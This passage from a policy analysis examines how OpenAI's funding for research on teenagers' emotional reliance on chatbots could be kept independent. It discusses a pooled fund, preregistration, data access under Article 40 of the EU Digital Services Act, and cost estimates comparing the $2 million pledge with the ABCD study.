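|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | General safeguards for independence | The network measures learning first and leaves compulsive use for later |
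| Controlling the data | Easier access, according to Macron's advisers | OpenAI shares totals but no individual records |
| Renewing grants | None that OpenAI mentions | OpenAI stops paying after an unwelcome result |
| Changing conclusions | Teams keep control | A team softens its own wording |
| Holding back results | Publication of all findings | Results come out years late |
| Publicising results | None that OpenAI mentions | OpenAI presents a cautious finding as good news |

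The publication promise would be stronger with a deadline, such as 12 months after the last data collection.

The most serious gap is probably renewal. OpenAI pledged a single sum and has not announced any further funding, but a measurement tool takes longer to build than one grant lasts. A team that hopes for more money in 2028 has a reason to avoid annoying OpenAI in 2027. The company could remove much of that pressure by committing several years of funding in advance, with no right to withdraw it because of a result.

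The Charter's annex on the research programme could prevent other problems, for instance by letting an independent committee choose the questions and teams. Committee members would need to disclose their own links with AI companies, because the field is small and OpenAI already works with an expert council on well-being, a network of physicians and the University of Tartu in Estonia.

### Stronger protections

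A fund with several contributors and an independent manager would give OpenAI less influence over renewals. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked in roughly this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry share its core costs, and its scientific committees choose and review studies of air pollution. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two large studies that had linked fine particles to early death. The industry had questioned those studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them.

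A pooled research fund would be weaker if only AI companies paid into it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other, but all three benefit if research finds that chatbots are harmless. Adding public money would help, as would a rule that a company can't withdraw its contribution partway through a study.

Preregistration would show which studies have begun and prevent a team from measuring ten outcomes and reporting only the two that turned out well. SmarterArticles points out that OpenAI does not require it in the $5 million programme. For the research network, companies would ideally also record their product changes, since those caused the problem in the Facebook experiment.

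Guaranteed data access would be the most valuable protection and probably the hardest to negotiate. A contract would have to list the records, the dates, and the permitted grounds for refusal. Safe Online's participants gave good reasons for withholding some data, such as its sensitivity and the ethical limits on sharing it, so an outside body should decide disputed requests.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already provides such a procedure for some services. A researcher applies to the national regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the study's funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The project must study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, or assess what companies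 do about them. If the regulator approves the request, the company must provide the data, although it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

This right applies only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. Classifying ChatGPT is harder because lawmakers wrote the Act for services that carry users' posts or search the web, while ChatGPT mostly writes its own answers. At the start of 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.

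Unless ChatGPT is designated, Article 40 gives researchers no right to its data. Even designation as a search engine might cover only answers that use web search. A teenager who tells ChatGPT about a quarrel may never trigger a search, so the conversations most relevant to emotional reliance could be excluded. Companion apps with fewer than 45 million monthly EU users would not be covered in any case.

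The independence condition could also be a problem for the research network, because a team funded by OpenAI would have to disclose that, and the regulator might question whether the team is independent enough to qualify. Passing the money through a fund that OpenAI does not control would make it easier for the team to show that it is.

### What $2 million buys

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study shows what it costs to follow children over many years. It enrolled about 11,880 American children aged 9 and 10 between 2016 and 2018. In 2020 the US National Institutes of Health and other federal partners committed nearly $290 million to continue it for seven years.

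$290,000,000 / 11,880 children = about $24,400 per child

$24,400 / 7 years = about $3,500 per child per year

$2,000,000 / $24,400 = about 82 children for seven years

That is fewer than five children for each country in the Coalition. The comparison is a little unfair because ABCD was designed around repeated brain scans and long visits to research centres, which are expensive. A study that only used questionnaires might cost $500 per child per year, though that figure is invented, if plausible. The pledge could then pay to follow 800 children for five years, with nothing left to develop the questionnaire. If a tenth of the remaining children dropped out between yearly rounds, about 525 would complete the fifth.

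The money buys more when spent on measurement tools, which is what OpenAI says it is for. The estimate below is for one scale of emotional reliance, first in English and then in another language. The prices are assumed and would vary a lot between countries.

| Work | First version in English | Each further language |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' salaries | $270,000 (two people for 18 months) | $40,000 (one person for six months) |
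| Translation and checking | None | $6,000 |
| Interviews with children about the wording, at $200 each | $12,000 (60 children) | $6,000 (30 children) |
| Trial surveys, at $40 per child | $80,000 (2,000 children) | $28,000 (700 children) |
| Psychologists' interviews to check validity, at $300 each | $60,000 (200 children) | None |
| Ethics review, data storage and publication | $28,000 | None |
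| Total | $450,000 | $80,000 |

The scale would cost $850,000 with French, Spanish, Portuguese, Swahili and Korean versions. The pledge would pay for two such scales and leave $300,000, perhaps for a shared chatbot test. Adding psychologists' interviews in every language would make the results more trustworthy, but 200 interviews per language would add $300,000 to the cost of each scale. Two scales would then cost $2.3 million, more than the pledge.

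The $2 million is reasonable for a first set of tools but far too small for a long study of children in several countries. It is also very small for OpenAI. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue (a recent month's income multiplied by twelve) had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $2 million about every 53 minutes, and its revenue has grown since. A study as expensive as the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study would cost about $41 million a year, or 0.2% of $20 billion.
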